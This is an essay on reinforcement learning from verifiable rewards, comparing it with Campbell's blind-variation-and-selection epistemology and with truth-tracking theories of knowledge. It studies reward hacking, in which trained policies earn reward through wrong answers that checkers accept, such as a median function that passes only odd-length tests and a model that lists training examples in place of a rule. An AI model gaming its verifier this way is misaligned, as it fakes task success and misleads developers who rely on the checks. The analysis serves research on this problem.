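# Selection on verifiable outcomes: when it produces truth-tracking models and when it produces reward hacking

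## Training a model on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to one problem, the program accepts some and rejects the others, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. No human has to demonstrate a solution or grade the reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) calls RLVR the dominant paradigm for scaling the reasoning abilities of language models.

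The procedure follows the pattern that the psychologist Donald Campbell called blind variation and selective retention, in which variants are tried and those that pass a selector are kept. But a checking program can pass a wrong answer, and training then retains that answer too. So the question is when RLVR produces a model whose answers depend on what is true, and when it produces one that exploits gaps in the checker.

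### One training step

Training starts from a base model, which has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because for any prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses. One step goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt. Sampling is random, so the responses differ.
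2. A program, the verifier, checks each response and returns a reward of 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own reward. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The training code changes the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage.

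The updated policy then generates the next batch of samples. The comparison with the group comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt, which is why practitioners often run it with many more samples per prompt, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

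For example, a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and a verifier runs each function on four test lists. The policy writes eight functions. Three pass and receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each function's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 for those that passed and 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 for those that failed. If all eight had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would have no effect on the weights.

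Suppose all four test lists have an odd number of entries, and one of the three accepted functions just sorts the list and returns the middle entry. This function is wrong for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where it returns 2 or 3 instead of the median, 2.5. Training still reinforces it exactly as much as it reinforces the two correct functions.

| Responses | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a perfect verifier |
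|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions that handle every list | 1 | +0.625 | +0.75 |
| One function that always returns a middle entry | 1 | +0.625 | −0.25 |
| Five functions that fail a test | 0 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

The single wrong verdict makes training raise the probability of the faulty function instead of lowering it. It also weakens the reinforcement of the correct functions, because the faulty function's reward raises the average that theirs are compared with.

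GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77 in this example. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that this gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, as the table does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The weight equals 2 at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The division therefore affects how fast a model learns different prompts, but the faulty function gets the same advantage as the correct ones with or without it.

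### What does the checking

The simplest verifier extracts the final number from a response and compares it with an answer key. Even this can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a program that compares strings and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. For code, the usual verifier runs the program against unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected result. Proof checkers such as Lean test whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, and Dafny does something similar for programs that carry a machine-readable specification. For agents that operate software, the verifier can inspect the state the agent leaves the environment in. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires at minimum that such a verifier return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete.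 A verifier can meet that condition and still check for something other than what the instruction specifies, so the project stress-tests its verifiers separately. *Checking the Checkers* also counts language models that judge other models' responses as verifiers, though these bring back much of the uncertainty that a fixed program was supposed to remove.

Rewards can also be partial. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote eight Dafny programs per prompt and earned some reward for programs that built but did not verify. Its reward rose quickly, but according to the paper, this does not by itself show that the model got better at writing verified programs, since part of the reward was for programs that only built.

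### Where the method came from

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer and then scores the policy's output. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a verification function, and presented the method as a simplification of earlier work. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, giving a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Half the prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with constraints that a function could test. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score did not change.

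*DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025), made the method famous. The team took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions, and trained it with GRPO on 16 responses per question. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, and did not constrain the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale training.

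By 2026 companies were doing this kind of training on a large scale. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) call reinforcement learning the central training paradigm for large models. Each step of their run used 1,568 prompts with 16 responses each, or about 25,000 attempts. These were the attempts left after the training code had removed groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The team no longer relied on pass or fail alone. They spent 12.7% of the computing cost on grading, partly to compare solutions that had all passed the tests, and built several layers of defence against reward hacking.

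### Correct responses, accepted errors and reward hacking

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides responses into three classes: correct responses, accepted errors (which fail the intended task but pass the verifier), and rejected responses. So that the classes don't overlap, the paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, though real verifiers sometimes do. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors, and it is one third in the median example. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximises the probability of acceptance, which is the combined probability of the first two classes. A policy that is correct 37.5% of the time and produces no accepted errors therefore scores the same as one that is never correct and produces accepted errors 37.5% of the time. Whether the hacked share grows during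 training depends on details of the policy that the reward does not measure.

The first formal definition of reward hacking is due to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They consider a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what training optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from the first to the second raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward:

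J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way round. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no two fixed plans produce such a reversal. But a reversal is possible if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable, meaning it allows no such reversals, only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of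 policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in a corrected version of the theorem.

Language models sample their responses, so the discouraging result applies to them, but it shows only that hacking could happen. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable if they rank even two policies in the set in opposite orders, and a given training run may never move from one of those policies to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

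By the strict definition, reward hacking occurs in a training run when reward rises while correctness falls. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any policy that earns reward through accepted errors, which are wrong responses that the checker passes. Suppose a policy starts with 25% correct responses and 12.5% accepted errors. If training takes it to 50% and 30%, it has hacked only in the loose sense, because it also got better at the task. It has hacked in the strict sense if training takes it to 15% and 70%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a third definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, typically the one before training. A run that climbs from 25% correct to 60%, then falls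 to 40% as reward keeps rising, would count as hacking under the strict definition but not under this one.

None of these definitions includes intent. The faulty median function may well begin as an unintentional mistake, like the ones that the tests catch and training makes less frequent. It becomes reward hacking when the policy produces it more often because it earns reward.

Random scoring noise, by contrast, gives the policy no trick to learn. If a verifier reverses one verdict in ten by chance, some wrong responses are rewarded, but no way of writing a response makes a reversal more likely. Gupta and Joshi call errors "systematic" only when they depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to trigger those errors.

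Training can also break down. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to failed runs, recommends examining the reward and the model's behaviour when reward rises but evaluation scores fall, and changing the training algorithm when entropy (the variety of the policy's outputs) collapses and then explodes. In one failure it describes, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Instability can also look like a loss of ability. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a case of multi-step tool use in which formatting failures hid a skill the model still had. Even rising reward with falling test scores is not conclusive evidence of reward hacking, because a model that has memorised its training problems shows the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires an audit, a separate and more trustworthy judgement of whether the accepted responses are correct.

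### Two answers

Optimism about RLVR rests on the kind of program that checks the answers. A learned reward model has blind spots, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find them. A compiler is fixed code, and Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that "the model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point, reasoning that a rule-based verifier stays accurate as the policy changes. DeepSeek-AI expected the method to solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard it is for people, and identified the lack of reliable rewards for tasks such as writing as the main limit.

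Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle". According to them, the mathematical argument that GRPO raises a model's success rate holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including its mistakes. Helff and colleagues, for example, asked models for a rule that explains why some trains run east and others west. Several models trained with RLVR instead listed the eastbound trains one by one. A verifier that checks only the resulting labels accepts the list, even though the verifier has no bug and the model has not tampered with it.

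Both sides can agree that no model will get a compiler to accept code that does not compile. They disagree about how often code that compiles, or passes the available tests, also does the task.

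## Selectionist theories of how knowledge grows

Long before RLVR, philosophers and psychologists asked whether an idea's passing a test is a reason to believe it. They asked this about science, where researchers try many ideas and keep a few, and about perception and learning in animals. Their theories explain how trial and error can fit ideas to the world. Donald Campbell, who developed the approach most fully, also held that an idea's survival alone is not evidence that it is true, and he tried to work out what else is needed.

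### Trial and error as a theory of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper described science as conjectures and refutations. Scientists propose hypotheses by whatever means they like and then try to refute them. Popper required scientific theories to be falsifiable, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* interprets this to mean that they must be able to undergo selection. He rejected the view that scientists derive theories from data. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* (Heintz, 2018) explains his argument that collecting data is never enough. Someone has to propose a hypothesis, which then gains support only by surviving attempts to refute it.

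Campbell (1916–1996), an American social psychologist, extended this to knowledge of every kind. He published his scheme in 1960 and revised it in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, which the journal *Evolution and Cognition* printed in 1997 with comments from colleagues. The scheme has three conditions: a source of variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way to preserve and reproduce the variants that pass. Natural selection meets these conditions, and so does an animal that learns by trial and error. Campbell made three claims:

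1. Every real gain in knowledge, and every improvement in the fit between a system and its environment, depends on blind variation and selective retention.
2. Many processes shorten the search, but these shortcuts are themselves gains in knowledge that earlier blind variation and selection produced.
3. The shortcuts also contain blind variation and selective retention somewhere in their own operation.

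A "blind" trial here is one made without knowing whether it will succeed, though it need not be completely random. Campbell reasoned that explorers who could foresee which trial would succeed would be using knowledge they already had. When they learn something really new, their successful trials start out as blind as their failures, and the environment determines which ones succeed.

Campbell's main example of a shortcut was vision. He called it a vicarious selector because an animal that sees a wall can rule out that path without walking into it. According to a passage by Richerson and Boyd that the journal's editors quote, feelings of reward and punishment work similarly, because natural selection has shaped them so that learning normally favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* also counts B. F.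 Skinner's operant conditioning, a theory of how consequences strengthen or weaken behaviour, as explicitly selectionist.

Vicarious selectors form a hierarchy, because each selector was once a variant that some more basic process selected. For example, natural selection tested the eyes that animals now use to test paths. A selector can therefore fail when conditions change. Kyung-Man Kim, one of the commentators in *Evolution and Cognition*, retells Campbell's example of fog and glass. Using sight to choose a path presumes that an animal can move through whatever it can see through. That was reliable enough where eyes evolved, but glass is solid despite being transparent, and animals can move through fog even though it is opaque.

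### Why survival justifies nothing by itself

Some philosophers answered the sceptic by arguing that we can trust our eyes because natural selection would not have left us with ones that regularly mislead us. Campbell thought this argument had some force for eyes but very little for scientific theories. He agreed with the sceptics that no one can prove that their beliefs match the world.

One of his reasons is that, logically, a successful prediction does not prove a theory true, because another theory might predict the same thing. Newton's theory predicts the period of the tides, the path of Mars and the curve of a cannonball. Astronomers and gunners observe all three, but the theory could still be false. A failed prediction does count against a theory, so testing predictions can weed out bad theories even though it does not prove the survivors true. The same logic applies to unit tests.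 The faulty median function passes the same four tests as the correct ones, so a pass does not show which kind the policy wrote.

His other reason was that the scheme fits too many things. Variation, selection, reproduction and splitting into new lineages described the free churches of the Appalachian Bible Belt, where his grandfather, uncle and cousins worshipped, as well as they described physics. The biologist John Maynard Smith had similarly argued, in a review of David Hull's evolutionary account of science, that Hull's explanation of why scientists in a research group cooperate would explain cooperation in a religious sect equally well.

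Campbell found the same mistake in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had modeled scientific change on the branching of the Romance languages. Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and Campbell wrote that Romanian would do just as well there with a dozen or so borrowed words for gathering cork. Sounds and words vary, and speakers pass some on and drop others, but Portugal itself has almost no effect on which ones they keep.

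Even when selection does adapt beliefs, it may adapt them to something other than the truth. Campbell argued that ancient city-states tended to do better when their people believed in rewards and punishments after death, because such beliefs made people cooperate and fight for the group. If he was right, selection fitted these beliefs to the needs of the city, and would have done so whether or not they were true.

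### Co-selection and the vehicle

Campbell argued that many forces select a belief at once and that the facts can be one of them, so he did not conclude that science is just another church. He called this co-selection. Sharks and killer whales look alike partly because the laws of hydrodynamics favoured the same shape in both. Their shapes also reflect the fast prey they hunt and the features each kept from very different ancestors (the killer whale is more closely related to the bear than to the shark). The mathematical theory of hydrodynamics is likewise shaped partly by how water behaves and partly by the conventions of written mathematics.

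Other co-selectors come from what Campbell called the vehicle, meaning whatever carries the knowledge. The picture in a mosaic of a street depends on the street, but also on the size of the stones, the available colours and the thickness of the cement. An artist can reduce the stones' effect by using smaller ones, but a perfectly flexible material would not hold a picture.

A vehicle for knowledge, such as a gene or a scientific community, must survive before it can carry anything, and this requirement is also a source of selection. A mutated gene must first be a stable molecule that cells can copy, and its protein must work alongside the organism's other proteins. Only then does the outside environment select among the resulting organisms, and only this last stage can improve their fit to that environment. Similarly, a scientific community must recruit young members, sell journals and find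 jobs for loyal followers. Campbell noted that it may give scientific honours to people whose real contribution is holding the group together. These pressures need not have anything to do with whether the community's beliefs are true.

These observations led Campbell to argue in *Evolution and Cognition* that selection justifies a scientific belief to the extent that it is plausible that "'the way the world is ...". A radar echo supports the belief that an aeroplane is overhead because an aeroplane would plausibly have helped to produce the echo. A detailed pattern in the echo strengthens the belief, unless the operator can explain the pattern by the workings of the radar set.

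Experiments give the world more influence over which theories are selected. Campbell explained this by comparing experiments with oracles. Some caribou hunters roast a shoulder blade and use the cracks to decide where to hunt, following rules that keep anyone's hunches from affecting the result. In some ancient Egyptian temples, priests could speak for a statue through hidden tubes. An experiment is like the shoulder blade because the scientists may hope for a certain outcome but have arranged matters so that they cannot control it. A good test also needs a result that depends on what is being tested, and the cracks in the bone have no connection with the caribou.

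In a 1970s paper from his work on evaluating social programmes, Campbell described a related problem, now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school project in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test, so the scores became poor evidence of learning.

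The law is about people with something to gain, whereas reward hacking requires no intent.

### The scheme applied to RLVR

Campbell did not write about training language models on checked answers, so the comparison below extends his terms to a case he never discussed.

| Campbell's scheme | Counterpart in RLVR | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Blind variation | The policy samples several responses | The base model already favours plausible responses |
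| Consistent selection by a vicarious selector | The verifier accepts or rejects | People design the verifier for a purpose |
| Retention | Training changes the weights | All responses depend on the same weights |
| Vehicle | The network and the text it writes | |
| Co-selection | Correctness, answer format, length limits and gaps in the verifier all affect reward | |
| A belief that the world helped to select | A response accepted because it is correct | Training selects behaviour, not belief |

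The ideas of the vehicle and co-selection apply best to training on verifiable outcomes. Just as a mutation must first be a working gene, a response must finish within the length limit and put its answer where the verifier can find it before correctness matters. Training therefore rewards good formatting along with good mathematics. Unit tests also show how the world can influence some of the selection but not the rest. If a median function is tested only on four lists of odd length, the true medians of those lists help determine which functions survive, but the true median of an even-length list has no effect.

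#### Proposals that are not blind

The first row is the poorest match. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before RLVR. Every answer on that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right once in a thousand. With blind guessing, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 samples would contain a right answer, and training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Aharon Kantorovich had made the general point about science in *Evolution and Cognition*, arguing that selection is futile unless something first narrows the field to a limited number of plausible variants.

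Critics have raised the same objection to Campbell's account of science. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that scientists construct theories deliberately, to explain something. Heintz adds that the knowledge that helps a scientist produce an idea also helps the idea succeed. For example, Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness there later helped it spread. The economist Elias Khalil argues that scientists anticipate their peers' criticism and shape their theories to meet it.

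Campbell replies with his second claim, that such foresight is itself the result of earlier selection. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) argues for this by elimination. If a process regularly satisfies some constraint, then either selection made it do so, or it was lucky, or something guided it in advance. Luck does not explain a regularity, and the guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. Heintz accepts that natural selection produced our basic mental abilities, but he doubts that learning works by blind variation. He also finds little support in psychology for Campbell's third claim, that blind trials still go on inside the shortcuts.

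Pretraining only partly fits the reply. The text that a base model learns from records a great deal of human trial and error, so the model's foresight does come from earlier selection. But pretraining calculates from the prediction error which way to change each weight, rather than trying random changes and keeping the good ones. People also wrote and preserved the text for many reasons besides truth.

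It may be better to treat blindness as a matter of degree. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes each idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker knew about that usefulness beforehand. By this standard, a policy is partly sighted from the start and becomes more so as training raises the probability of responses that earn reward. But it learns to anticipate the verifier's verdict, adapting its proposals to the judge as Khalil's scientists do. This brings the proposals closer to the truth only to the extent that the verdict depends on the truth.

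#### Retention in shared weights

Heintz's other main objection is that retention in science involves too little faithful copying for selection to explain much. Genes are copied almost exactly, but people rebuild ideas each time they pass them on. Someone who hears *Little Red Riding Hood* will infer that the wolf is cunning even if the storyteller never mentions it, and a mathematician who hears a proof fills in steps that the speaker skipped. The versions stay similar because people with the same background tend to rebuild them in the same way.

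A policy does not keep copies of its accepted responses either. Training adjusts the weights, and the policy then writes something new. The difference matters for predicting what will spread. In the simplest model of selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, the share pᵢ of each type changes from one generation to the next according to its fitness wᵢ and the average fitness w̄:

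pᵢ′ = pᵢ · wᵢ / w̄.

In the median example, 25% of the functions are correct, 12.5% return a middle entry and 62.5% fail. If passing the tests makes a function twice as fit as failing them, the average fitness is 1.375, and after one generation the shares are about 36%, 18% and 45%. The shares of both kinds of accepted function have grown by the same factor, so accepted errors still make up one third of the accepted functions.

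The model assumes that each type reproduces separately. In a neural network, reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others that use the same weights, including responses to different prompts. Two kinds of response that earn identical rewards can therefore spread at different speeds, and the equation cannot predict which will become more common.

#### A selector that people design

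Khalil calls Campbell's account of science artificial selection, like the breeding of farm animals, because it benefits the selector. The label suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) even better, because people design a verifier for a purpose, while natural selection has none. A breeder can select for a trait other than the one they want. Similarly, a laboratory that wants functions that compute medians can end up selecting any function that passes four tests.

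People design the verifier, so they can also repair it. When developers test a verifier before training, as the UI-Mate project does, they add another level to Campbell's hierarchy, in which the verifier is itself one of the variants being tested. Evolution may need many generations to correct an eye, while an engineer can add a missing test case, such as a list of even length, in a minute. But the engineer has to think of that case first, whereas eyes have been tested in situations that nobody had to imagine.

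Some rewards don't test answers against the world. For example, training can reward whichever answer most of the model's own samples agree on, which selects for agreement whether or not the answer is correct.

#### Behaviour and belief

Campbell's criterion applies to beliefs, but the verifier checks only a response. In 1960 he defined knowledge to include any stored program that adapts an organism to its environment. By that definition, what a policy learns about exploiting a gap in its tests counts as knowledge of its environment. In his last paper, Campbell abandoned the definition and used "knowledge" only for vicarious processes such as vision, thought and the exchange of beliefs in conversation.

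Under the revised definition, it matters how a policy arrives at its answer. Models trained with RLVR often write out an attempt, check it and start again. Such a check acts as a vicarious selector within the response, and a policy that relies on it may come closer to what Campbell meant by knowledge. But training strengthens checking only because checking makes the answer more likely to be accepted. The sociologist Georg Simmel pointed out in 1895 that selection confounds the true with the useful.

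#### From description to justification

Epistemology traditionally asks which beliefs people have good reason to hold. Even a complete account of how selection led people to their beliefs would not answer that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an evolutionary account can compete with traditional epistemology, replace it, or supplement it, and Campbell belongs to the last camp.

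In his last paper, Campbell largely accepted the objection. He wrote that selection theory cannot show that science finds the truth, but that if we assume it sometimes does, we can use the theory to explain how and to recommend practices that give the facts more influence. He particularly emphasized replication, because the fear that others will fail to repeat an experiment keeps scientists honest.

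The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* reports that the philosopher Michael Ruse distinguishes between using an evolutionary analogy to find new ideas and using it to justify conclusions. The comparison with RLVR can be used only in the first way. It gives a reason to look for what, other than correctness, could have got a response accepted, but whether a given verifier's acceptances can be trusted depends on evidence about that verifier. Campbell proposed that sociologists ask scholars about their publications, "If you are wrong about this, who will notice?" In the case of the function that returns a middle entry, nobody will notice the error during training until someone adds a list of even length or audits the code.

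## Truth-tracking, and whether selection for success produces it

An answer can be right by luck. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, describe a man who looks at Big Ben at three o'clock and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock. The clock had stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so he would have believed the same thing at five to three. His belief does not track the truth, because it does not depend on what time it is.

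Selection keeps whatever succeeds, including Sam's belief. Philosophers have debated since the nineteenth century whether selection for success nevertheless favours beliefs that depend on the facts. They were thinking of animals and scientists, and only some of their arguments apply to a model trained on checked answers.

### Nozick's definition

The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988) gave four conditions for a person S to know that p:

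1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

A true belief tracks the truth when it also meets the third and fourth conditions. Sam's belief fails the third.

These conditions concern situations close to the actual one. Suppose Henry, driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. If the area is full of papier-mâché copies, he does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have seen a copy and believed the same thing. If all the copies are in another country, they don't prevent him from knowing.

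Even when p is true and S believes it, the fourth condition can fail, as a case by Gilbert Harman shows. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report the death but later falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. That person would have stopped believing it after reading any later edition, so the belief is true only by luck.

*Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited* (Melchior, 2021) gives a fuller version of the definition, which compares only situations where S uses the same method. Nozick added this restriction because of cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. She nonetheless knows that he is well, because she is relying on her eyes and not on the family.

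The definition can be applied to a language model by substituting answers for beliefs. A model's answer tracks the truth if the model, using the same method, would have answered differently had the correct answer been different, and would still have answered correctly under small changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as rewording the question.

### Mathematics and the memorised answer key

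The third condition can fail to exclude lucky beliefs about mathematics. Roland and Cogburn suppose that Sam's calculator has a fault that makes it call every number prime. He enters 131,071, which is prime, and believes the calculator. His belief is true by luck, as it was with the clock. But 131,071 could not have failed to be prime, so there is no possible situation in which Sam believes it is prime and is wrong. On the standard reading of such conditionals, he meets the third condition automatically.

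The philosopher Timothy Williamson's remedy is to ask whether the same method could easily have produced a false belief about something else. Sam's method could, because the calculator also displays "prime" if he enters 131,073, which is 3 × 43,691. Roland and Cogburn object that a helpful demon might ensure that the broken calculator displays only correct answers. Sam's method would then never go wrong, although the calculator still could not recognise a prime. One can reply that the calculator tracks the truth only in combination with the demon. Likewise, a model whose wrong answers are removed by a filter tracks the truth only in combination with the filter.

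Suppose a model has memorised the answer key to a test of 500 mathematics problems. It scores 100%, but applying Williamson's remedy shows that it does not track the truth. If someone changes a number in a problem so that the correct answer changes, the model still gives the old answer. It also repeats any mistake in the key.

Memory can still provide knowledge. Someone who has memorised a good table of primes knows that 131,071 is prime, because whoever compiled the table checked. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, but it distinguishes corrections a model inherits from people, made before its training ended, from a process that lets new errors change the model's answer, as when it runs its own code and a test fails. The memorised key provides only inherited corrections, and only for 500 questions.

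Truth-tracking is therefore relative to a range of questions. The function that sorts a list and returns a middle entry tracks the median of lists of odd length, since its output changes as it should when the numbers change, but it fails on lists of even length. Anyone who claims that a model tracks the truth needs to specify which questions the claim covers.

### Reliability, accuracy, calibration and sincerity

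According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a different test in 1979, under which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. He left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. The proportion can cover only actual uses of the process or possible uses as well.

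A reliable process can produce a belief that doesn't track the fact it is about, because reliability describes a process over many uses, while tracking connects one belief to one fact. Melchior discusses an example from Ernest Sosa. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his building and later believes that it is in the basement. Bags almost always get there, so his way of forming the belief is very reliable. But he would have believed the same thing if this bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief does not depend on what happened to it. Intuitively, Ernie knows where the bag is, which is a serious objection to tracking as a theory of knowledge. The tracking conditions can still be used to ask whether an answer depends on a fact.

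Accuracy on a test is the share of questions a model gets right, so a model that has memorised the answer key gets full marks. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often events happen, so events given a 10% chance should happen 10% of the time. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who announces a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without looking at the sky. Sincerity means saying what one believes, as Sam does when he tells a passer-by that it is three o'clock. A liar may give answers that don't track the truth even though the liar's beliefs do.

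### The case that selection favours truth

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. What an animal does depends on what it believes about its surroundings.
2. True beliefs lead to successful action more often than false ones.
3. Animals that act successfully leave more offspring.
4. Offspring inherit their parents' ways of forming beliefs.
5. Selection therefore favours ways of forming beliefs that yield true ones.

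The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in 1969 that creatures whose inductions are consistently wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Many vision scientists agree, and *The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) quotes a standard textbook according to which vision is useful precisely because it is accurate. Campbell believed that scientific theories, too, had sometimes come closer to the truth, but he thought this argument gave much less reason to trust theories than to trust eyes.

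The third and fourth premises are ordinary biology. Most of the dispute is about the first two, and about what "true" means in the second.

#### Simmel: useful first, true afterwards

The argument assumes that truth and usefulness are separate, so it needs an explanation of why they go together. Georg Simmel proposed in 1895 that they were never separate. Coleman (2002), in *Taking Simmel seriously in evolutionary epistemology*, translates and defends Simmel's article, in which "true" is the name people give to ideas that regularly lead to beneficial action. For Simmel, knowledge is "first useful and then called true". People can still check one idea against others, as a geometer checks a theorem against the axioms. But he holds that only successful action supports the system as a whole, and that animals with different needs will have different truths.

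Campbell agreed that different animals perceive different worlds, but thought that a complete physics could account for all of them. He also pointed out that a biologist watching a rat distinguishes the maze from what the rat knows about it, and he saw no reason to drop that distinction when studying humans. Coleman replies that the biologist can see both the rat and the maze, but nobody can compare human experience with the world from outside that experience.

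Whether or not that reply works for people, the developers of a model are in the biologist's position, because they can read both the test suite and the definition of a median. The function that returns a middle entry earned its reward but is still wrong. Simmel could answer that it will eventually harm someone who relies on it, but then he would be using "usefulness" to mean something broader than passing the tests.

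#### Plantinga: the right behaviour from false beliefs

In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that selection for successful behaviour need not produce true beliefs. Selection acts on what animals do, and many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same action. In his example, an early human named Paul might run away from a tiger because he thinks it is a friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes that running away is the best way to do so. Or beliefs may not influence behaviour at all, in which case selection cannot favour true ones. Plantinga concluded that if people evolved and there is no God, the probability that their minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. He argued that this undermines all the beliefs of anyone who accepts evolution and rejects God, including their belief in evolution.

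Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that selection can only act on variants that exist, and that Plantinga had imagined false beliefs that would have worked without showing that such variants were available or did equally well. Paul's beliefs also save him only when running is the right thing to do. He would need a different false belief to make him hide from a tiger or warn his children, while the single true belief that tigers are dangerous covers all these cases.

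Like Paul, a model solving math problems can succeed for the wrong reasons. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, and a verifier that checks only the final answer will accept it. Crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. How long a trick like this lasts in training depends on how many of the training problems it gets wrong.

#### Van Fraassen: success without truth

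Scientific realists often say that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen offered a Darwinian explanation instead. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the remaining ones succeed. He compared this to a mouse running from a cat, which we can explain without supposing that the mouse correctly sees the cat as its enemy, because species that failed to cope with their enemies have died out. Van Fraassen accepted that successful theories capture real regularities in what people observe, but he denied that their success obliges anyone to believe their claims about things nobody can observe.

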